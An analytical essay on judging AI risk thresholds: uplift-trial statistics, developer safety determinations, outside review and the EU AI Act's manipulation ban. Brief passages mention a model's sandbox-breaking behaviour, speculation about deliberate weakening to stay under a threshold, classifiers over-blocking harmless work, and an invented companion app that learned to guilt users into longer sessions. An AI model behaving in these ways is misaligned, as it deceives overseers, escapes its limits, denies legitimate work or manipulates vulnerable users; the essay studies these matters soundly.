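One argument for using a ratio is that it is easy to understand and allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring systems. A ratio works reasonably well for success rates but less well for ratings. On a scale from 0 to 10, plans that score 2 and 4 have a ratio of 2. If the same scale ran from 1 to 11, the same plans would score 3 and 5, and the ratio would fall to 1.7.

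The ratio becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has made something newly possible, and would give such a model the highest level of scrutiny. But a small trial can produce an infinite ratio by chance. If the true success rate without the model is 5%, a control group of 20 people will contain no successes about 36% of the time, and a single success in the group using the model would then make the ratio infinite.

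Small success rates also require large trials. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for the number of people needed in each is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

Here a is the success rate without the model, b is the rate with it, and p is the average of the two. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%, meaning that four out of five such trials will detect the effect if it is real. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the formula gives about 435 people per group, or 870 in all. A rise from 20% to 45%, which would satisfy the 25-point rule, needs about 54 per group. An evaluator who cares about small gains from a low baseline may therefore need eight times as many participants as one who cares only about large gains.

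### Statistical and practical significance

A threshold based only on statistical significance, with no test of practical significance (whether the effect is large enough to matter), would make the verdict depend heavily on the size of the trial. If 5 of 100 people succeed without a model and 10 of 100 succeed with it, the difference is not statistically significant, because chance would produce a difference at least that large about 18% of the time. With the same success rates but 500 people in each group, that probability falls to about 0.3%, which is significant by any usual standard. A developer could therefore make a finding of significant uplift less likely by recruiting fewer people.

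Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend choosing the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern and running a trial with a 95% chance of detecting it. In the worked example, that would raise the required sample from 435 to about 719 people per group. Published studies are far from this standard. Of the nine earlier evaluations listed in their review, four give no sample size and only one released its data.

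The paper uses a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest worrying effect. A threshold that high would make trials cheaper, since large effects are easier to detect, but it seems risky. A model that quadrupled the success rate would pass, and none of the ratios in the review is higher than about 2.5.

A statistically non-significant result is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which put the burden of proof on the claim of safety. Evaluators first name an uplift that would worry them, such as a doubling. They can conclude that the model is below the threshold only if the data rule out an effect that large.

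Researchers who measure many things at once must also choose whether to correct for the number of comparisons. If a model has no effect and they run 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 is tested at the 0.25% level. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such a strict correction can hide real risks, and recommend reporting results both with and without it. Gupta and colleagues made the correction part of their rule.

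Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a real gain much harder to detect. Suppose a model raises the average rating of plans by one point on an 11-point scale, individual ratings have a standard deviation of two points, and 45 plans made with the model are compared with 90 made without it. If this were the only comparison, the gain would be statistically significant about 78% of the time. After correction for 20 comparisons, it would be significant only about 39% of the time.

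### The laboratory trial and its two answers

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They publicly registered the main outcome before starting, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

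Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of people with AI models and 18.8% of those without would succeed. With so few successes, they could learn little from the main comparison. They later calculated that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from AI access.

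To get more out of the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI help made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there was a 95% probability that the true ratio lay between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, it carries less weight than the one they had registered.

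At the lower end of the interval, AI access makes success about a quarter less likely. At the upper end, it makes success more than two and a half times as likely. Under a "twice as likely" rule, the trial is therefore compatible with both answers: the true uplift could be significant or not. The interval does not make them equally probable, however. If the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a ratio scale, the chance that success at least doubled is about one in eight. Other rules give clearer verdicts, but they do not agree:

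| Rule for significant uplift | Result when applied to the trial |
|---|---|
| Completion of the core tasks is higher by a statistically significant amount | Not met: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| AI probably helps with a typical task | Met: 85.5% probability |
| AI at least doubles success at a typical task | Undecided: interval from 0.74 to 2.62 |
| AI multiplies success at a typical task by at least five | Not met: the whole interval is below five |
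| AI adds at least 25 percentage points to completion of the core tasks | Not met: interval from about −10 to +7 points |

The last interval comes from a standard calculation using the numbers of people who finished. It shows that a trial can be large enough for one definition of significance but far too small for another.

Results for one of the easier tasks, growing cells in culture, depended on which participants the researchers counted. When they included everybody and treated dropouts as failures, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). The researchers did not correct for testing four tasks separately. A Bonferroni correction would have required P < 0.0125, which neither result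 met.

Measures of progress looked better for AI than the main outcome did. The AI group succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Someone who defines uplift as reducing the time or expertise a task requires could reasonably cite these results, even though AI access did not increase completion of the core tasks.

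The trial also shows that careful planning does not remove every later decision. After it ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for one task because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one reliably. They did this before learning which results belonged to which group, so they could not have used the change to favour either side. They conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but brought a "modest" benefit, which is a fair description but still relies on words of degree.

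The result is also limited to models from mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders, November 2026) presents a new analysis of participants' conversations, which found that those models had often given incorrect advice and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Better advice may not be enough to help novices in a laboratory, but the trial cannot show that current models provide little uplift.

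### The Amazon and Nemesys study

Amazon's safety framework refers to "material" uplift, and in July 2026 Gupta and colleagues published a detailed attempt to turn the word into a test, with conditions they call Threshold Exceedance Criteria. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 usable "red teams". In security, a red team plays the part of an attacker, and in this study each team was one person. The group sizes in the paper's results add up to 531, a small unexplained discrepancy.

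Participants worked in one of four domains (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) and in one of three groups. The first group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. The second wrote a plan without the model, and the third wrote one with it from the start. This let the researchers measure "generative" uplift (help writing a plan from scratch) separately from "revisionist" uplift (help improving an existing plan).

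The measure of revisionist uplift has a weakness because nobody revised a plan without the model. The first group had four more hours to work on the second day, so some of the apparent uplift could come from the extra time rather than the model. The paper describes the study as a randomised trial, but its account of the groups explains only how the researchers tried to balance participants' earlier experience with language models.

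Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped produce. Two technical experts and two specialists in how attackers operate rated each plan independently. They scored qualities such as accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale and gave the likelihood of success as a percentage. If two scores differed by at least three points, or two percentages by at least 30 points, the researchers brought in another expert. They then averaged all the ratings. For example, if the first two experts gave a plan 2 and 8 out of 10 and the third gave it 7, its score would be 5.7.

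Gupta and colleagues do not report how often graders agreed, or how often they needed an additional expert. This matters because two experts could differ by 29 percentage points on a plan's chance of success without triggering the rule for adding another grader, although an average gain of 10 points is enough to count as material. Averaging across dozens of plans reduces the effect of random differences between graders, but it would not show whether a different panel, with a different idea of what makes a plan likely to succeed, would have reached the same verdict.

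Uplift counted as material only if the gain on at least one measure was statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction and equal to at least 10% of the measure's range, which is one point on the 11-point scale. Both conditions had to hold for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Because the rule requires both statistical and practical significance, neither a tiny effect in a huge trial nor a chance result in a small one would normally pass.

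Requiring both kinds of uplift is harder to justify, because an attacker needs only one effective way to use a model. If the model is better at writing plans than at improving them, the attacker can start with it. The study found statistically significant changes in opposite directions for the two kinds of uplift in at least one domain. Under its rule, a large gain for people who started with the model would not count if the model did nothing for people who had already written a plan.

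Only the radiological domain met the test for material uplift:

| Domain | Plans written or revised with the model | Share rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

The chemical result shows how much a model's ability can differ from the uplift it provides. Experts rated the technical instruction in 69% of the chemical plans as equal to an expert's or better, but the model did not improve the plans enough to count as uplift. The study's cut-off for instruction quality was 10% of plans, so an evaluator who used only that criterion would have put all four domains over the threshold.

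The radiological finding is less clear than it appears in the table. The rule requires gains in both comparisons, but the text describes significant radiological gains only for plans written from scratch. Elsewhere the paper calls the result "slightly above" the threshold, so with a somewhat higher cut-off, the paper might have found no material uplift in any domain.

Most of the cut-offs were matters of judgement. After discussions with experts, the researchers settled on 10% for expert-level instruction and 70% for the share of plans for which the model gave interactive technical help. They do not derive the minimum gain of 10% of the scale, or the size of disagreement that brought in another grader. The 5% significance level is a convention.

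Cut-offs for a further criterion, the reliability of the plans, came from records of past plots, but using these records did not remove the need for judgement. One part of the criterion required chemical plans to have an average estimated chance of at least 55% of leading to the delivery of a weapon, while radiological plans needed only 7%. Chemical plans averaged 11% and failed, and radiological plans averaged 23% and passed. Swapping the two cut-offs would have reversed both results. The radiological cut-off also rests on just 3 successes in 42 past cases, so a few more or fewer successes would have changed it considerably.

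Amazon was testing its own model before release, and its staff helped to design the criteria. Blind grading protects the ratings from bias towards the company, but not the choice of baseline or cut-offs. It counts in Amazon's favour that the company published a finding of material uplift in its own product. It then added safeguards and found that the modified model no longer met the criteria. Hong and colleagues were more independent of the companies whose models they tested, but not completely, because the Frontier Model Forum helped to fund their trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board.

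## How AI developers have decided whether a threshold was crossed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 with its existing safeguards and Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 adds classifiers for biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. The relevant threshold was significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and at the time it covered all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, but did not conclude that it had.

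### Claude Opus 4 and the bounds on uplift

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic's threat analysis supplied two bounds for the result. Uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk, and uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. The control group averaged 25%, so the ratios were roughly:

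Opus 4: 63% ÷ 25% ≈ 2.5

Sonnet 4: 42% ÷ 25% ≈ 1.7

Anthropic reports the two models' uplift as 2.53 and 1.70. Both figures are below 2.8, so on a literal reading both models posed an acceptable risk. The company nevertheless judged the Opus 4 result "sufficiently close" to the bound that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3.

That caution was reasonable because the trial was small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given a ratio of 2.86, above the bound. In a group of ten, one participant scoring 30 points lower would have made that difference.

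No model could have reached the upper bound of 5 times the control group's score. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high. Anthropic also gave an alternative upper bound, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it was also impossible to reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could therefore show that the risk was acceptable or be inconclusive, but it could not show that the risk was significant.

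Most of Anthropic's other evidence also came with bounds. The company distinguishes "rule-out" tests, which show that a model is below a threshold, from harder "rule-in" tests, which show that it is above the threshold.

| Test | Bound | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to acquire a weapon | 2.8 times or less is acceptable, 5 times or more is significant | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
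| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Probing by biosecurity specialists | None | Substantially more risk at some stages | Some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |

Anthropic used judgment in interpreting these results rather than applying the marks mechanically. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one virology task, but Anthropic did not rule it in. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out mark on both virology tasks, which put it in a middle zone that called for more evaluation, but Anthropic ruled it out. The company explained that Sonnet 4's virology scores were below the rule-*in* mark, which is a much easier condition to satisfy than being below the rule-out mark. Anthropic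 also discounted two other tests, one because an older model had passed it and the other because human grading made the scores unreliable. A different team with the same results could have defended giving ASL-3 protections to both models or to neither.

A decision Anthropic made before these tests may explain the outcome better than any single score. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after its previous release to give its next, most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to be ready before the need arose and to start improving the safeguards early. Anthropic could therefore apply the protections to Opus 4 without showing that the model was dangerous, as long as the evidence fell short of showing that it was safe.

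The activation report also words the threshold in two ways. The first refers to help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, and the second, in a footnote, refers to help in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Under the footnote's wording, significant help with a single stage would be enough to cross the threshold.

### The zone of ambiguity

Nine months later, when Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, it wrote that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it, a situation it called the "zone of ambiguity". In biology, the example it gave, its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high.

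Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Hong and colleagues' trial has the same limitation. When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, an evaluator has to choose between quick tests that nearly every new model passes and slow tests whose results apply to older models.

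Anthropic protected its own models without settling whether they had crossed the threshold. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, and it conceded that its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case" for doing so. A company may adopt safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger, but competitors and legislatures will probably want evidence that the danger is real before they act.

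### How Anthropic redefined its AI research threshold

The same problem arose with automated AI research, which involves no laboratory work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Five weeks later, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) counted the threshold as met if either the company's models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five) or AI progress had doubled in the sense described earlier.

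Anthropic described the new text as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance. The new text resolved the confusion between doubling progress and doubling researchers' productivity, but it replaced a fixed historical period, which an outsider could at least try to measure, with a baseline that nobody can observe. It also shifted the focus from what a single model could do to the rate of progress that the company observes or expects.

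In September 2026 Anthropic applied the revised thresholds to Claude Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (2026) treats it as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. On AI research, the company found that the model was far from replacing its staff, and said its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development.

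That phrase can be read as a stricter test than the one in the policy. Suppose that progress runs at 2.1 times the baseline rate and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The part due to AI is

1 + 0.8 × (2.1 − 1) = 1.88

Under version 3.1, this would cross the threshold, because progress has more than doubled and automation produced most of the gain. But if AI must account for the whole doubling by itself, 1.88 is not enough. The threshold also includes the word "sustained" but doesn't specify a duration.

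### Judging each model against the last one

Anthropic's decision on CB-2 relied heavily on comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that the company had placed below the threshold. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses behind that earlier decision. This works somewhat like precedent in a court. Evaluators who accept the earlier decision and see similar results will probably agree on the new one, even if they could not agree on a definition of CB-2.

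The drawback, as in the sorites argument, is that if each model is only modestly better than the last, evaluators could repeat "not much different" until the models have improved enormously. In November the AI commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reported such a step from the system card for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work expert teams did with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Thezvi agreed but wanted to know what number would have changed the decision. One candidate is the feasibility score, since no team's report had scored above 3 out of 10. Announcing a threshold score in advance would at least stop the standard from drifting with each release.

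### Several readings of one acceleration

The AI research threshold has produced the clearest public disagreement over a determination. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thought that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration but was very unsure of that figure. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 for another model, Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models, so the choice of models alone moved the result closer to 2.

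According to thezvi, the system card for Mythos 5.2 gave an estimate of 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic refitted its statistical model 100 times, and 32 of the results were 2 or more. The company still placed Mythos 5.2 below the threshold.

Others read the evidence differently. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' report on the acceleration. She wrote that it looked to her as if the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed" (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

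The readers judged different models and had different access to the data, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, the published estimates of the acceleration are much closer together than the verdicts. Most of the disagreement seems to be about how to treat an estimate just below 2 whose interval extends above 2. The definition in version 3.1 does not specify how sure Anthropic must be that progress has doubled.

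### Comparing decisions across companies

OpenAI has reasoned about cyberattacks much as Anthropic reasoned about biology. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published in February 2026, treated that model as having "High" cyber capability as a precaution. In August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the next level up. Less than a month later, on 1 September, *Path to Astra* rated the model "Critical" outright, the first OpenAI model to receive that rating.

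Anthropic reached the opposite verdict on its models' cyber capabilities. It found no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities, and it later put Mythos 5.2 below its second cyber tier. thezvi reports that this tier requires a model to run operations completely autonomously, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That test measured how well the model finds known flaws, which is different from developing new attacks and carrying them out.

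The two companies could have reached opposite verdicts without being inconsistent. OpenAI may have a more capable model, a Critical level that is easier to reach than Anthropic's second tier, or staff who require less evidence. Separating these explanations would require giving both companies' evaluators the same results and asking each team to apply both policies.

Google's alert thresholds make verdicts harder to compare because they add a stage before the full duties of a Critical Capability Level. If evaluators at Google and Anthropic each thought their company's model was close to a dangerous level, but couldn't tell whether it had reached it, Google could record an alert and assess further, while Anthropic might apply full safeguards at once, as it did in 2025. The two models would then have different protections even though the evidence and the evaluators' beliefs were the same.

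Amazon's minimum for material uplift, a gain of 10% of the rating scale, can be roughly compared with Anthropic's bounds. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, participants with Opus 4 scored 38 percentage points higher than the control group, and those with Sonnet 4 scored 17 points higher. Both gains exceed Amazon's minimum, but Anthropic applied stronger safeguards only to Opus 4. The comparison is incomplete because Amazon also had other conditions and the two studies used different marking schemes. Even so, it shows that a gain one company's rule counts as large can be acceptable under another's.

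There is less public evidence outside biology. Anthropic withheld some CBRN bounds and results from its 2025 system card because they were sensitive. It ran no chemical tests of its own and relied partly on analysis by British and American government institutes. For nuclear and radiological risks, it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shared only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic did not publish the results. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but outsiders cannot tell whether two companies with similar nuclear results would have made the same decision.

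### What "cannot rule out" settles

The precautionary default is to treat a threshold as crossed unless evaluators can rule that out. This often makes decisions easier to reproduce, because people who disagree about whether a model is dangerous may agree that nobody has shown it to be safe. Suppose five evaluators put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 20%, 35%, 45%, 60% and 70%. If the threshold counts as crossed only when the chance is above 50%, they split three to two. But all five would treat it as crossed if the rule were to do so unless the chance is below 5%.

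But the default moves the disagreement to weaker models. If the same evaluators put the chance for another model at 2%, 3%, 4%, 7% and 10%, they all agree that it probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but they split three to two on whether they can rule out that it has. Sonnet 4 was arguably such a case. Its uplift score ruled out the need for ASL-3 but its virology scores did not, so Anthropic had to decide which mattered more. "Ruled out" is itself a qualitative threshold unless someone specifies how small the remaining chance must be.

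Anthropic has not applied the default in the same way to every threshold, as its decisions on Opus 4 and Mythos 5.2 show:

| | Opus 4, biological uplift | Mythos 5.2, research acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate and bound | 2.53, against a bound of 2.8 | 1.88, against a bound of 2 |
| Verdict if the best estimate decides | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Verdict if crossing must be ruled out | Treated as crossed | Treated as crossed, because the interval reaches 2.28 |
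| Anthropic's decision | Treated as crossed | Not crossed by this model |

There may be good reasons for the difference. In 2025 the 2.8 bound marked the top of the acceptable range, Anthropic's other tests also pointed to higher risk, and the company had already planned the safeguards. The research threshold is a single line at 2, and crossing it mostly affects how the company argues for safety and who reviews the argument. But someone who expected Anthropic to follow the same precautionary default it used for Opus 4 would have predicted the wrong decision for Mythos 5.2.

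The default also becomes less informative as models improve. Once models pass every quick test, evaluators can no longer rule anything out, so they will give the same answer for each new release. That answer is consistent, but it no longer separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

Precaution also hinders legitimate users. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Anthropic's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests with Claude Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, than with its predecessor. The drop was about 40% for biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If it is right, many of the earlier blocks probably stopped harmless work.

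Anthropic reduced its reliance on the AI research threshold when it became hard to rule out confidently that a model had crossed it. It committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing two existing models is easier than comparing one with an abstract definition, although "clearly" still leaves room for judgement.

### When a company judges its own model

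Developers have an interest in whether a model is found to have crossed a threshold, because that finding can mean extra safeguards, closer scrutiny or a delayed release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final determination. The blogger thezvi called the company's reasons for placing Mythos 5.2 below the research threshold "motivated grasping at straws" and speculated that Anthropic had deliberately weakened the model to stay under 2. The evidence that it did so is slight. METR had tested an earlier version that was stronger at AI research than the released one, but a developer might have many reasons for changing a model before release.

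Self-interest can also favour finding that a threshold was crossed. Anthropic chose stronger safeguards for Opus 4 when its own bounds would have allowed weaker ones, and it told prospective investors that it had met the research threshold. Reputations for caution and for building powerful models both have commercial value. An outsider who sees only the verdict cannot tell how much any of these interests influenced it.

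The companies have responded mainly by using outside reviewers. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Anthropic had also commissioned a review from METR for a pilot risk report in 2025. Version 3.1 of its policy requires outside reviewers to have relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company and incentives to be candid. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments, including any disagreement, within 30 days of receiving a risk report.

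However, the policy requires a full review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version of the risk report is "significantly redacted". The company therefore has to judge its own model before it must let anyone else check that judgement, and "significantly" is also a matter of degree. Version 3.2 partly addressed this by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request a review.

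METR's work shows that outside reviewers can disagree with a developer in public, but also that the public may be able to check little of the disagreement. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could have shown other developers how to go faster.

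## Impairment, distortion and significant harm in the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, national regulators called market surveillance authorities can overrule a company's assessment of its own AI system. Each of the 27 member states appoints its own authorities. If authorities in two countries interpret "significant harm" differently, the same chatbot could be legal in one country and illegal in the other.

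National authorities have been able to enforce the Act's ban on manipulative AI, Article 5(1)(a), since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### The ban on manipulation and its origin in consumer law

In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the practices the Act prohibits. It divides Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

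1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
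4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The drafters took "materially distorting" and "appreciably impairing" from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which protects consumers from misleading and aggressive selling. The Directive defines materially distorting consumers' economic behaviour as appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. AIPPI's *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation* notes the resemblance, and the Commission calls the Directive a possible source of inspiration for interpreting the ban.

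Regulators can therefore draw on two decades of consumer law. In *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority need only prove that a practice was likely to affect the average consumer's decision, not that it changed anyone's behaviour. That decision can be as small as choosing to enter a shop, as the Court held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013). The Commission cites the same ruling for the point that even accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way.

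The average consumer is someone reasonably well informed, observant and cautious, taking into account social, cultural and linguistic factors. Judges and officials use their own judgement to decide how such a person would typically react, and an authority does not have to show that a practice misled any particular share of people. If a sales message misleads 30% of those who see it, one judge might conclude that a reasonably careful person would see through it, as most people did. Another might think that a message that misleads so many would probably mislead the average person on a busy day. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court added that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions, which makes the definition more realistic but also gives judges more to disagree about.

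Consumer law thus settles whose point of view to take and what an authority must prove, but not how large an impairment has to be. It gives no guidance on "significant harm", because the Directive does not require such harm.

### How the Commission explains the terms

The Commission issued its guidelines partly to ensure that authorities apply the bans uniformly. For most of the terms of degree, its explanation uses another term of degree:

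| Term | The Commission's explanation | What a regulator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Materially distorting | A substantial impact that undermines free choice, rather than a minor influence | How much influence is substantial |
| Appreciably impairing | A substantially reduced ability to make informed and autonomous decisions | How large the reduction must be, and from what starting point |
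| Informed decision | One based on understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect one's behaviour | How much people must understand |
| Reasonably likely | A plausible link to a harm that the company could reasonably have foreseen | Whether plausible is enough, or the harm must be probable |
| Significant harm | Significant adverse impacts on health or on financial and economic interests | When an adverse impact is significant |

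The explanation of "significant harm" is circular. The explanation of "appreciably" may even raise the threshold by using "substantial", because in ordinary English an effect can be large enough to be appreciable without being large enough to be substantial.

The Commission gives more help by listing factors to consider when judging harm: severity, context and cumulative effects, scale and intensity, the vulnerability of the people affected, and duration and reversibility. It derived these factors by analogy with other EU laws, citing two Court rulings about protected natural sites. The list should stop regulators from overlooking something important, but it does not rank the factors, so two regulators could disagree about whether mild harm to a million people outweighs severe harm to ten.

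The guidelines also support both narrow and broad readings of the bans, so a regulator could cite them to justify either. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere most with other people's freedom and carry the highest fines. But it also cites the Act's aim of a high level of protection, and asks authorities to consider indirect and systemic harm when they assess whether harm is significant.

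The examples are more useful, at least for cases that resemble them. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count as significant harm, but serious injury and encouragement to self-harm do. A therapeutic chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefits outweigh it. A music service that detects users' moods is unlikely to cause significant harm if it avoids playing too many depressing songs.

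### One companion app, two regulators

The ban can apply to AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, but it does not cover all of them. The Commission illustrates the harm the ban is meant to prevent with an app that makes users emotionally dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour. In another example, a human-like companion makes people more engaged but falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

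An invented case falls between them. A companion app has 200,000 users, and its developer trained it to prolong conversations. The app learned to respond to goodbyes with messages about how lonely it will be. Compared with a version without them, these messages raise average use from 40 to 52 minutes a day. Now 4,000 users spend more than five hours a day on the app, and many of them report sleeping badly and seeing less of their friends. The developer has added a reminder to take breaks.

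| Question | A regulator who would ban the app | A regulator who would not |
|---|---|---|
| Is the app on the market? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it use a manipulative technique? | Yes. It learned to exploit guilt, and the ban does not require human intent. | No. The behaviour was incidental, and the developer took preventive measures. |
| Does it materially distort behaviour? | Yes. Lonely users lose much of their ability to decide when to stop. | No. The average user stays 12 minutes longer. |
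| Is the harm significant? | Yes. Thousands of people lose sleep and company, day after day. | No. The effects are mild and would fade if people stopped using the app. |
| Did the app cause it, or is it likely to? | Yes. The developer could have foreseen it when it rewarded long conversations. | No. These people were already lonely and had other reasons to sleep badly. |

Better evidence would help most with the last question. The developer could follow heavy users who had been randomly assigned to each version and compare their sleep. Better evidence would help much less with the question about behaviour, because the regulators disagree about whom to consider. The Commission starts with the average member of the group the system targets, but it lets authorities look at specific individuals when the average is "difficult or ineffective" to assess, for example because the manipulation is highly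 personalised. A regulator who considers the average user will find a delay of 12 minutes, while one who considers individuals will find people who cannot stop. Both approaches are defensible because a companion app adapts to each user.

Because all the conditions must hold, small differences in judgement can compound. Suppose each regulator has an 80% chance of answering yes to each of the four disputed questions, independently of the other answers and of the other regulator. The chance that one of them bans the app is

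0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

and the chance that they reach opposite verdicts is

2 × 0.41 × 0.59 ≈ 0.48

If the case for a ban is weaker, so that a regulator has only a 30% chance of finding each condition met, the regulator would ban the app less than 1% of the time, and two regulators would disagree in fewer than 2% of cases. Requiring several conditions therefore helps regulators agree that harmless products are legal, but it does much less to ensure that they agree on the products that most resemble what the legislators wanted to ban.

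### "Significant risk" and the high-risk exemption

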